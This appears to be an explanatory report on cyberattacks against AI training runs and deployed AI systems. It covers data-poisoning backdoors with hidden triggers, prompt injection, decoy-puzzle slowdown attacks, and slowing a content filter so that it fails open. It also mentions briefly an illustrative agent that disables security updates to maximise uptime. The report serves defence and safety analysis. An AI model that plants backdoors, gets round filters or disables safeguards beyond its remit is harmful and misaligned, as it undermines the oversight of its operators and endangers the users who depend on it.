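# Cyberattacks on connected AI systems and their effect on safe AI development

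## What connected AI systems are made of and how they can be disrupted

A connected AI system is an AI model together with the computers, networks, software, tools and machines that train it, run it and let it act. The model is a very large set of numbers that does nothing on its own. It needs a data centre to produce it, servers to run it and ordinary software to make it usable, and attackers can attack all of these as they would any other networked computer. AI also adds some weaknesses of its own. A cyberattack might halt a model's training, copy the finished model, corrupt the data it learns from, or turn a working AI against the organisation that runs it. Such attacks matter for AI safety because they can make a particular system more or less dangerous, and because they can change how quickly AI develops and how much safety research people finish in the meantime.

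### From training data to a working system

Developers of a large language model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, begin by collecting an immense number of examples from across the internet, which they filter, remove duplicates from and put into a standard form. This makes them dependent on material written by strangers. They also depend on strangers' code, because training software uses third-party libraries, many of them open source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists these libraries among the things an attacker might modify, along with details as small as the random number generator.

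The training run that follows is a long computation. Its first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Some developers own their chips and others rent them. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so losing either power or cooling stops the run. With this many machines, something is always breaking, so developers save checkpoints, copies of the run's state from which they can restart.

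Developers then train the model further on narrower data and on feedback. All this training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of what that money buys is contained in the weights, which are stored as a set of files. Anyone who copies these files can run the model if they have enough chips.

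Servers load a finished model's weights and use them to answer requests, a process called inference. People rarely use a model on its own. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many organisations that build on AI host none of this themselves. They send requests over the internet to someone else's servers, so their products go down when those servers do. Developers also keep updating a system after release, often through more training, which gives further chances to an attacker who missed the original training run.

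An AI agent, a model that pursues a task over many steps, needs still more components. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists external tools, external data sources, memory and planning software alongside the model, and treats each as another way for an attacker to get in. If the tools include a robot arm or a vehicle, a network fault can cause a physical accident.

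Connected AI systems also include monitors. Microsoft lets customers of its AI cloud service place checks at four points in an agent's work: the user's input, the action the agent proposes to send to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. These checks also rely on AI models, which flag harmful content and run on servers, so they can go down. The effect of an outage depends largely on what the rest of the system does when a monitor stops working.

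### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they break: availability (the system works when people need it), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) or confidentiality (its secrets stay secret). NIST classifies attacks on AI the same way, except that it follows the AI field in using "privacy" instead of "confidentiality". The term covers leaks of a model's weights as well as its training data.

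Energy-latency attacks target availability. The attacker needs only ordinary access to the model, and sends it inputs that use so much computing time that other users can't get a timely answer. Backdoors compromise integrity. The attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger pattern, and the model learns to link the pattern with the answer the attacker wants. The model behaves normally until the pattern appears in a live input. Confidentiality is lost when an intruder copies the weights from a server, or when a user works out details of the model from its answers to queries.

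These labels describe the harm an attack does, not the method it uses. For example, data poisoning, or planting material in training data, can make a model useless for everyone (availability) or change its answers to a few chosen inputs (integrity).

NIST wrote the definitions above for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast. According to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, NIST's taxonomy for generative AI also covers supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents. A supply-chain attack compromises a supplier or shared component to reach everyone who uses it. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material an AI reads, and the AI wrongly treats that text as instructions.

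Failures of availability, integrity and confidentiality are harder to separate in systems of agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a hypothetical group of agents that keep replanning and handing one another vague subtasks because of a small flaw in the software coordinating them, and the extra traffic strains the system. Some agents start producing false outputs, which others accept as true. In the confusion, one agent picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and exposes sensitive data. All three properties fail, and no single bug accounts for all of it.

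### Four states after a disruption

For safety, what the AI does after an attack matters more than which security property the attack breaks. The AI may stop working. An attacker may alter it so that it still works for its usual owner but behaves in ways its developers did not intend, as a backdoored model does. An attacker may take it over, so that it uses its own access to do what the attacker wants. Or the model may be intact and do what users ask, but run without safeguards such as a filter, a monitor or a human approval step. Safeguards can also be lost without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is assigned to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid reboots.

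The state an attack leaves a system in depends on which part it hits as well as which security property it compromises. In a loss of availability, for example, the model stops if an attacker floods the servers that run it. If the attacker floods the servers that run its monitor instead, the model keeps running unmonitored in some designs.

Theft leaves the original system unchanged, but the stolen copy is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues observe that nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights for download), that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it outside monitored environments. The same is true of a stolen copy of a closed model. A thief who takes an agent's login keys instead of its weights has nearly taken over the agent, since other systems will accept the thief's commands as the agent's own.

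### One attack, two hospitals

Two hospitals could use the same AI agent to manage their supplies. This would be a modest step from current practice. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* describes growing use of machine learning to predict discharges and support operational decisions.

The first hospital lets its agent read stock levels, email suppliers, amend contracts and pay invoices. Staff set these permissions once, at installation, and made them broad to save trouble later. The second hospital lets its agent read stock levels and draft orders. A buyer approves each order, and the agent cannot pay anyone.

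Now an attacker compromises a minor tool that both agents use to track deliveries. The first hospital then faces roughly the situation in a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, where an attacker gains all of a procurement agent's privileges and can rewrite contracts and approve payments without setting off alerts. The logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays discovery. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged party to act for them.

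In the second hospital, the tampered tool can falsely report that a shipment of saline has arrived. If the agent then drafts a foolish order, the buyer will probably catch it. It's worse if the agent drafts no order at all, because the buyer sees only the orders that were drafted. The hospital therefore still needs somebody to count the shelves now and then. But its loss is a late delivery, while the first hospital might lose the money in its bank account.

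Suppose instead that, for three days, the attacker cuts both hospitals off from the company that runs the model. The second hospital still has an old rule on a local computer that reorders any item when its stock falls below a set level, so the outage only annoys its staff. The first hospital no longer has anyone who places orders by hand, and its wards begin to run short. Stopping can therefore endanger patients, even though it sounds like the safest thing an AI could do. The model is the same in both hospitals, so the danger depends on whether the hospital has another way to order supplies.

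The two hospitals differ in the access they gave their agents and the fallback they kept. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the first hospital should not be using its agent, and the second hospital's agent is arguably a borderline case.

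### Failing closed and failing open

A safeguard on an AI system fails closed if the system stops when the safeguard breaks, and fails open if the system carries on without it. Electronic locks involve the same choice. When the power fails, a lock on a vault should stay shut, while one on a fire exit should open.

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a real case of failing open. It documents the filter that screens the inputs and outputs of models on the Azure OpenAI service. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes anyway, unfiltered. The response carries the ordinary success code, with an error message in one of its fields to show that filtering failed. Microsoft advises developers to check for that message, and they can make the system fail closed by discarding any response that contains it. Developers who don't check won't notice that the response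 was unfiltered. The documented behaviour also seems to imply that an attacker could bypass the filter just by slowing it down.

For many uses this default is easy to defend. Most requests are harmless, and if every request waited on the filter, a fault in the filter would take down every product that depends on the service. The default is harder to defend for an agent that can spend money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a person. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. These recommendations conflict unless the designer decides which actions should stop and which should continue. In the hospital, payments and changes to contracts could fail closed while stock counts continue, and urgent orders could go to a named member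 of staff, who must be available to respond.

An attacker can exploit either default. If payments halt whenever the payment check is down, breaking the check is an easy way to halt them. If they continue, an attacker who breaks the check can easily get a payment through unchecked. The designer is choosing which of these outcomes an attacker can cause, and should pick the one the hospital can tolerate for a few days.

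### The dispute over tampering

In the hospital cases, the model is presumed sound and the trouble lies around it. Bengio and colleagues, whose summary of AI systems as targets is the closest to an official one, also consider trouble inside the model. They list prompt injection, corruption of the databases an AI relies on, and supply-chain compromises as ways to manipulate a model, extract sensitive information or produce harmful output. They single out tampering, which means interfering with an AI's development to change how it behaves in use. A tamperer could insert a backdoor or give the model a hidden objective that guides what it does. The stakes are highest where the AI is used for sensitive work. For instance, an organisation that uses a compromised AI in its cyber defences may be vulnerable to other attacks.

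They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that nobody had established whether tampering is feasible in practice, although researchers had trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. They also report disagreement about future risks. Some researchers argue that more capable models will be able to carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour, and that attackers will be able to plant objectives that are hard to detect. Some also fear that tampering could give one person or a small group covert influence over very capable models. Others believe that security measures will be enough to protect AI systems from tampering.

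These views conflict less than they appear to. The worried researchers mostly describe what happens once a hidden objective is in the model, while the confident ones discuss keeping tamperers away from it. A hidden objective could be both nearly impossible to find and very hard to plant. The confident view is thinly sourced. Bengio and colleagues cite only Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* (2025) for it, and they cite the same work for the worried view. Much depends on whether a developer can vouch for every person, software package and dataset that touched the model. Outsiders can't easily judge this because developers generally publish little about how they build and safeguard their most advanced systems.

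### Immediate danger and pace

The discussion so far has covered immediate danger, meaning whether disruption makes a system more likely to cause harm. Disruption may also affect pace, meaning how much safety work gets done before more capable systems arrive. An incident can matter for one and not the other. A training run that an attacker has halted endangers nobody while it is down, but the delay may matter a good deal to the developer's rivals. A hijacked hospital agent is dangerous right away, though it probably doesn't affect when the next generation of models appears.

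Bengio and colleagues observe that fast development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management and makes it harder for institutions to build the capacity to govern AI. But slowing development doesn't necessarily help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer will have a much more capable system in twelve months, but the safety work for that system will take eighteen, a shortfall of six months. An attack then knocks out the developer's data centre for three months. If the safety researchers need the same chips, both dates slip by three months and the shortfall is still six. If they can work without the chips, it falls to three. If the developer moves them to rebuilding the data centre and then skips tests to make up for lost time, the shortfall could end up larger than before. And if a rival was only two months behind, a system of the same capability still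 arrives in month fourteen, from a company whose safety work may be further along or may have barely started.

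## Attacks that stop training runs and AI services

The three-month outage in that example is fictional. Real stoppages range from a few minutes, when one chip crashes, to more than half a year, when a drone hits a data center. Their effects also depend on whether the model is still in training, when nobody relies on it yet, or in service, when a hospital or bank may rely heavily on it.

### Why one failed chip can halt thousands

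The chips in a large training job work in lockstep. Developers divide them, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, and give each group a different share of the training data. At every step, each group calculates how to change the model's weights to fit its share better. The groups average these changes over the network, all apply the result, and start the next step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step takes about 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of nearly 100,000 GPUs.

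Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPARe* that the average needs a result from every group, and that a group usually can't produce one with a chip missing. One dead chip therefore leaves all the others waiting. They can't continue without it, because standard communication software needs a complete list of members when it starts, so every machine has to reconnect and reload the last checkpoint. A slow chip can be nearly as bad as a dead one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training Llama 3, describes single GPUs, called "stragglers", that still worked but slowed thousands of others.

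An attacker can therefore interrupt a run for a few minutes by crashing one machine, without controlling the whole cluster. But chips also fail on their own. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the failure rate of one H100, a common AI chip, at about one per 50,000 hours, or nearly six years. A cluster of 16,384 then has a failure about every three hours, and a cluster of a million has one every three minutes. Developers had to cope with constant failures long before anyone attacked them, and much of what they built for that purpose also limits the damage from small attacks.

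### How often to save

With checkpoints, a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. But saving takes time, so a developer can save too often as well as too rarely. John W. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found the best interval between saves for the mainframes of his day. His derivation is longer than the one below but gives the same result.

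Let C be the time it takes to save, M the mean time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving uses up a share C/T of the machine's time. A random failure falls, on average, halfway between two saves and so wastes T/2 of work. With one failure every M minutes, that comes to a share T/(2M). Altogether:

$$\text{share of time lost} \approx \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

A longer interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, a point that *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) also makes. Setting them equal gives Young's formula, and putting that interval back into the sum gives the loss:

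$$T = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad \text{share of time lost} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2C}{M}}$$

Young applied the formula to an IBM installation that took 15 seconds to save and ran for 14.7 hours between failures. The result was a save every 21 minutes, which by the same formula loses about 2.4% of the machine's time.

Suppose that in a modern training run, saving takes 1 minute (C) and failures come 180 minutes apart on average (M). The developer should save about every 19 minutes and will lose about 10.5% of the time. If an attacker doubles the number of failures, M falls to 90 minutes, the best interval shortens to about 13 minutes, and the loss rises to about 15%. A run that would have taken 90 days then takes about 95. Because the loss grows with the square root of the failure rate, the attacker would have to quadruple the failures to double the loss. A developer who didn't notice the attack and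 kept saving every 19 minutes would still lose only about 16%.

An attacker can do somewhat more damage by timing the failures, which Young assumed come at random. If the attacker knew the schedule and could make every failure fall just before a save, each one would waste a whole interval of work instead of half an interval on average. With M still at 180 minutes, the loss would be about 16%, the same as from twice as many random failures. Saving at irregular times would remove most of that advantage. Young knew that real failures often come in bunches, because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. The same could happen to a developer who has not fully removed an intruder.

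### How the formula compares with Meta's clusters

The best-known public figures on training interruptions come from Llama 3. Over 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions, 47 planned and 419 unexpected. That is one unexpected interruption every 186 minutes, close to the 180 in the example. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Even so, more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

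With a one-minute save, Young's formula predicts a loss of about 10.4%, slightly more than Meta's total loss, so Meta's saves probably paused training for less than a minute each. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) says that large systems write most of a checkpoint in the background and pause training only for seconds, which is the likely reason. With a five-second pause, the best interval between saves is under six minutes and the loss is about 3%. That leaves up to 7% for everything else, or roughly 13 minutes per unexpected interruption, most of it presumably spent restarting.

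Failures should rise in proportion to the number of chips, but upkeep also matters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs. At that rate per GPU, a job on 16,000 GPUs would fail about every half hour, but Llama 3's training run went about three hours between failures. Salpekar and colleagues report that a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with nearly 4 for Llama 3. With eight GPUs per server, the later job was interrupted about every 2.6 hours, only slightly more often than Llama 3 was on half as many chips. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, did better still on a smaller cluster of 9,600 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 97% of its time over three months was useful, despite 38,236 detected explicit failures, most of which can't have stopped a whole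 run for long.

When Meta's method was used on 100,000 GPUs, failures interrupted training every 18 minutes and recovery took 10 minutes, leaving only 8 minutes in every 18 for training.

| Meta training job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | Useful time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, in lockstep | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours | over 90% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Later job, in lockstep | about 32,000 | about 2.6 hours | 95–97% | Salpekar and colleagues |
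| Largest cluster, in lockstep | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Largest cluster, redesigned | about 98,000 | 18 minutes | 80% | Salpekar and colleagues |

A cluster in that condition is far more fragile than the formula suggests. If an attacker doubled the failure rate, the cluster would fail every nine minutes but need ten to recover, so the run would make almost no progress. Meta's redesign restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the failed one while the other groups keep training, and the whole cluster stalls for about three minutes instead of ten. By the same rough arithmetic, doubling the failure rate would still leave about two thirds of the time for training. Meta built this to cope with broken memory chips and buggy drives, but it would also make sabotage much harder.

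### What the formula leaves out

Young's calculation assumed that restarting takes no time. Daly's later refinement, described in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), adds recovery time, but a better saving schedule can't do much when restarting causes most of the loss. Lee and colleagues project that a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would fail every five minutes and could need more than an hour for each full restart, so nobody could train on it in lockstep. They propose giving groups of GPUs overlapping shares of the data, so that the surviving groups can supply whatever a failed group was computing. In their simulations of such a cluster, this cut training time by 40–50% compared with ordinary duplication of the work.

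The formula also assumes there is working hardware to restart on. Meta keeps a few spare GPUs ready, which is enough to replace a failed chip but would not help if a whole data hall failed.

An attacker who crashes a machine on day 50 of a 54-day run sets the developer back by minutes, but one who deletes every checkpoint sets it back by 50 days. Modern recovery methods may make checkpoints a little easier to destroy. To save time, some keep recent copies in the machines' own memory, and in Meta's redesign a recovering GPU fetches the latest state directly from its neighbours, but these copies disappear if the site loses power. Copies in long-term storage survive a power cut, but an intruder with the training job's login keys can probably erase them if the job can write to that storage. A daily copy that the cluster cannot alter would limit the loss to about a day, plus the time it takes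 to find the intruder.

On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven machines, in investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. If a fault corrupts the numbers without crashing the run, the latest checkpoints may also be corrupted, in which case the developer has to restart from an earlier one. After a deliberate attack, the developer would also have to establish that the checkpoint it restarts from is clean.

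### Routes to a longer stoppage

An attacker who wants to stop a run for weeks will therefore look for something that all the machines share, most obviously power or cooling. In *AI Sovereignty*, a model of how nations compete over AI, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list chips, electricity and water among the points where an adversary could degrade a country's AI capacity by physical or cyber means. They also note that current AI hardware gives off so much heat that it needs liquid cooling. Operators control the cooling pumps and chillers with ordinary networked computers. If an attacker shuts off the pumps, the chips should switch themselves off before they are damaged, and the stoppage lasts until the operator regains control. It lasts longer if the attacker also defeats this protection and ruins equipment that takes months to replace. Much milder heat also affects a cluster, and Meta noticed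 that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because of midday warmth.

The power supply has a weakness more particular to AI. When tens of thousands of GPUs pause or resume together, the site's demand can change by tens of megawatts at once, which Meta described as stretching the limits of the grid. An attacker who could repeatedly stop and start a large cluster might disrupt power well beyond the data centre, and the grid operator might disconnect the site to protect other customers.

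Attackers could also disrupt training less noticeably through cluster management software, which assigns machines to jobs, watches for faults, removes bad servers and installs updates. Meta's engineers rarely had to intervene in Llama 3's training because the software did nearly all of this work, so it had authority over every machine. One Meta tool collects data from all GPUs every 5 to 20 seconds to find the faulty server when a job hangs, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 test failures. An intruder who could forge that data might get the system to remove healthy servers and keep faulty ones.

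Updates are probably the more serious danger, because they reach every machine, including the spares. *TrainMover* lists urgent security patches, firmware and drivers among the routine reasons for interrupting a training job. A small accident at Meta shows what a bad update could do. A firmware bug switched some of its solid-state drives to read-only, and the drives then failed with critical errors. If an attacker put a similar fault into an update for every drive in a cluster, checkpoints would be little help until engineers had reinstalled the machines from trusted copies, which would take days or weeks rather than minutes.

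### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The longest stoppage so far was caused by drone strikes, not hacking. On 1 March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Another drone landed close to an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged that too. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported that AWS described structural damage, loss of power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out the fires. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services were down in the region in the first hours.

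AWS had planned for the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones" within 100 kilometres of one another. Each has separate power, cooling and networks, so the others can take over if one fails. But an attacker can choose to hit two distant buildings on the same day, which accidents rarely do. The strikes in the Emirates knocked out two of the three zones on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* lists disruption at three large banks, two payment companies, the delivery and ride-hailing platform Careem and the data company Snowflake.

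Further strikes on the Bahrain region in the following weeks set recovery back, and after a second zone there failed in April, the whole region was offline. At the end of April, 37 services in the Emirates were still disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September, AWS gave up on restoring anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). Work continued on the other two Emirati zones, and AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quoted the company as saying that most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still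 reach.

Much less is known about how the strikes affected AI models than about what they did to the buildings the models run in. The American military runs Anthropic's model Claude on AWS for some intelligence work, and an Iranian news agency said that Iran had chosen the Bahrain site to learn how such centres support the military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that AWS declined to comment on that and that it remains unknown whether any military computing was affected. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States. RUSI, a British defence think tank, considers it very unlikely in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that Iran knew whether either enemy used the buildings for military computing. Neither Kahn nor Tom's Hardware names a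 training run that the strikes halted.

A cyberattack on a cloud provider could reach much further than these drone strikes did. Chan observed that earlier AWS failures caused by software had spread around the world, whereas the physical damage from the strikes stayed local. Distance does not protect against a fault in software that every region runs. A cyberattack would normally leave the machines intact, so recovery should be quicker unless the attack destroys data. Customers in Bahrain who had no copy elsewhere lost their data permanently, and an attacker who erased both the data and the backups over the network would cause the same loss.

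### When there is nowhere to move to

AWS advised its Gulf customers to move elsewhere, which is feasible for a bank's website but harder for a big training run. Meta's 100,000 GPUs fill several neighbouring buildings on a single high-speed network, and few companies have another cluster like that sitting idle. Spare capacity of any kind is scarce. In Haranas's report, Justin Copie, who runs a firm that sells AWS services, said people don't realise how little computing capacity there is for running AI. A developer that lost its main cluster would have to wait, or take chips away from serving customers or from other research.

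Meta's redesign keeps each group of GPUs inside one building and places other groups in other buildings, mainly because the links between buildings are slow. It might also let a training run survive the loss of a building, if the checkpoints and management software were elsewhere, but the run would still stop if the campus lost power.

The harm from an attack also depends on where the data centers are. Bisnow, a property news outlet, judged the economic harm in the Gulf minor because the Emirates and Bahrain are peripheral markets, but argued that destroying the right few sites in a major American hub could cause havoc. Those sites are hard to identify. RUSI points out that most governments don't know in detail which critical services depend on which data centers, or where those data centers are. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers, and customers' work can move between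 sites from day to day, which makes it harder for an enemy to pick a target or a government to decide what to protect.

### Flooding a model and making it overthink

Attackers can make a finished AI model unavailable by overloading its servers. Flooding a website with traffic is an old technique, and it also works on AI services. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks, though existing users could still log in. AI services are attractive targets because each request takes much more computing than loading an ordinary web page.

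An attack needn't use up all the capacity to ruin the service. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average time a request takes, including the wait, is

$$W = \frac{S}{1-u}$$

where S is the time needed to serve one request and u is the share of capacity in use. At 80% of capacity, a request takes five times as long as it would on an empty server. At 95%, it takes twenty times as long. Real AI servers handle many requests together and don't follow this formula exactly, but they get slower in much the same way as they fill up. Users then make things worse by trying again, as does software that repeats failed requests automatically.

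Models that reason at length before answering are easier targets for the energy-latency attacks in NIST's classification, because a long chain of reasoning uses a lot of computing. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoy puzzles in the kind of public web content that a model looks up while answering a question. The model worked through the puzzle as well as the question, then gave the user an appropriate answer, so nothing looked wrong. The researchers tested OpenAI's and DeepSeek's reasoning models of the time and measured slowdowns of up to 18 times on one set of questions and 46 times on another. These were the worst cases, on models that are now nearly two years old, so they don't indicate what a typical attack would achieve today.

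A small number of such requests could slow a service for everyone. Suppose a service runs at 80% of capacity, and one request in a hundred picks up a decoy that makes it take 18 times as much work. Total work rises by 17%, which brings the servers to about 94% of capacity. By the queue formula, all requests then take about three times as long, including those without a decoy. If two requests in a hundred pick up the decoy, the work exceeds capacity and the queue grows until requests start to time out.

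The usual defence against flooding is to limit how much any one sender can request. This works poorly against decoys on web pages, because the requests that use the most computation come from ordinary customers who don't know they are part of an attack. A developer can instead cap the length of the reasoning, but a cap low enough to stop the decoys will also cut off people with hard questions, who often have the most reason to use such a model. A better option is to set the cap by task, so that an agent checking a proof can reason for longer than one looking up a delivery date.

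The same methods could work on the AI models that screen other models' inputs and outputs. This matters most where content passes through unscreened when the filter fails, as it does by default with Microsoft's.

### Shared clouds and the outages of November 2026

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model also depends on the services the model's developer uses. These may include a cloud provider, which depends on its own login system and network. If the product needs four such services, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, all four are up at the same time about 99.6% of the time. That is about 35 hours of downtime a year, compared with about 9 for a single service. Paying for a second model as a reserve helps a good deal, unless both developers rent servers from the same cloud provider.

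The outages of November 2026 gave an idea of how far such dependence goes. Between 11 and 17 November, separate failures hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

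These outages are still useful evidence about attacks because they show how much stops when a shared service stops, whatever the cause. They also suggest that defenders can take down their own systems without any attack. Organisations were hurrying to patch software flaws that AI had found, and hurried patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. Patching more slowly lowers the risk of an outage but leaves an opening for intruders. Even trying each patch on a few machines first leaves the remaining machines exposed for a little longer.

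### When stopping is safe

A halted training run is about as safe as a stopped AI can be, and the developer loses money and time, as it would in a deliberate pause. The main worry is that an attacker with enough access to stop the run may also have been able to copy or change its checkpoints, and the crash could distract from this. A developer under pressure to restart quickly has a strong incentive to skip the checks that would reveal the theft or tampering.

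When an AI service goes down, the harm depends partly on how long people can manage without it and how long the replacement takes to start. Outages of the same length can therefore do different amounts of harm, even if the models are equally good. The grounding of flights was expensive but safe, because aircraft at the gate can wait for hours. For aircraft already in the air, controllers need another means of guidance within minutes. A translation service can usually be down for an afternoon without hurting anyone. If a model that checks card payments for fraud goes down, the bank has a few seconds per payment before it must either refuse the customer or take the risk. Vehicles that lose their connection on the road have particularly little time.

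The replacement has to be out of reach of whatever stopped the original. Gulf companies with backups in another region were running again while others were still waiting for AWS. Companies whose only backup was in a neighbouring building in Bahrain lost everything, although that arrangement would normally be sensible. A manual procedure is the most independent replacement, provided enough people still remember how to carry it out.

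Agents are harder to restart safely than chatbots because they may stop halfway through a job. A training run can go back to its last checkpoint and lose only time. But if an agent pays an invoice and loses its connection before recording the payment, going back to its last saved state won't undo the payment, and the agent may pay again. Banks and database engineers dealt with this problem long before AI by giving each action a unique number, so that the receiving system ignores repeats, and by grouping steps so that either all of them happen or none do. An agent that clicks through web pages designed for people often has neither protection.

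## Tampering with training data, software and models

Tampering is harder to recover from than a crashed training run or an offline chatbot because nothing seems to need restoring. A tampered model still answers questions and a tampered software package still does its job, so the owner keeps using them and may pass them on to others. Backups also help less than usual because every copy saved since the tampering contains it.

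An attacker can tamper with the data a model learns from, the software it depends on, or the memory that holds its weights while it runs. Prompt injection instead works through the input to a finished model and leaves the model unaltered.

### Poisoned documents and hidden triggers

To plant a backdoor in a language model, an attacker can invent a trigger phrase, publish documents in which some unwanted behaviour follows it, and hope that a developer collects them for training. The model learns to predict what text comes next, so if gibberish always follows the phrase, the model learns to write gibberish after it. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the backdoor because testers don't know the phrase.

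In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack their largest model. That model trained on 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Researchers used to measure these attacks by the share of the training data that the attacker controls, which made large models look fairly safe. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, attacking this model would take about 155,000 documents of the length the team tested.

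The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, as they normally do. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

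The researchers scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's writing, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, while the models wrote normally without it. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

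Clean text probably doesn't dilute the attack because it almost never contains the trigger, so it doesn't counter the association the model learns. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean data. If the result holds for bigger models, attacks get easier as training sets grow, because a developer who collects more of the web collects more pages that strangers can edit, while the attacker needs no more of them.

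Writing gibberish is harmless, though, and probably easy to teach. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned two chat models to answer harmful questions they would otherwise refuse when a trigger appeared. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Answering harmful questions would be dangerous in a deployed model. But to plant that behaviour this way, an attacker has to add poisoned examples to the much smaller dataset that developers use late in training, which they often buy from contractors. Nobody has studied closely how hard that is.

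Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model was also small by leading developers' standards, so the figure of 250 documents is best read as a warning about how the attack scales.

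### Clean data that activates a backdoor

In those experiments, adding clean data made little difference. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made an attack succeed that had failed without it.

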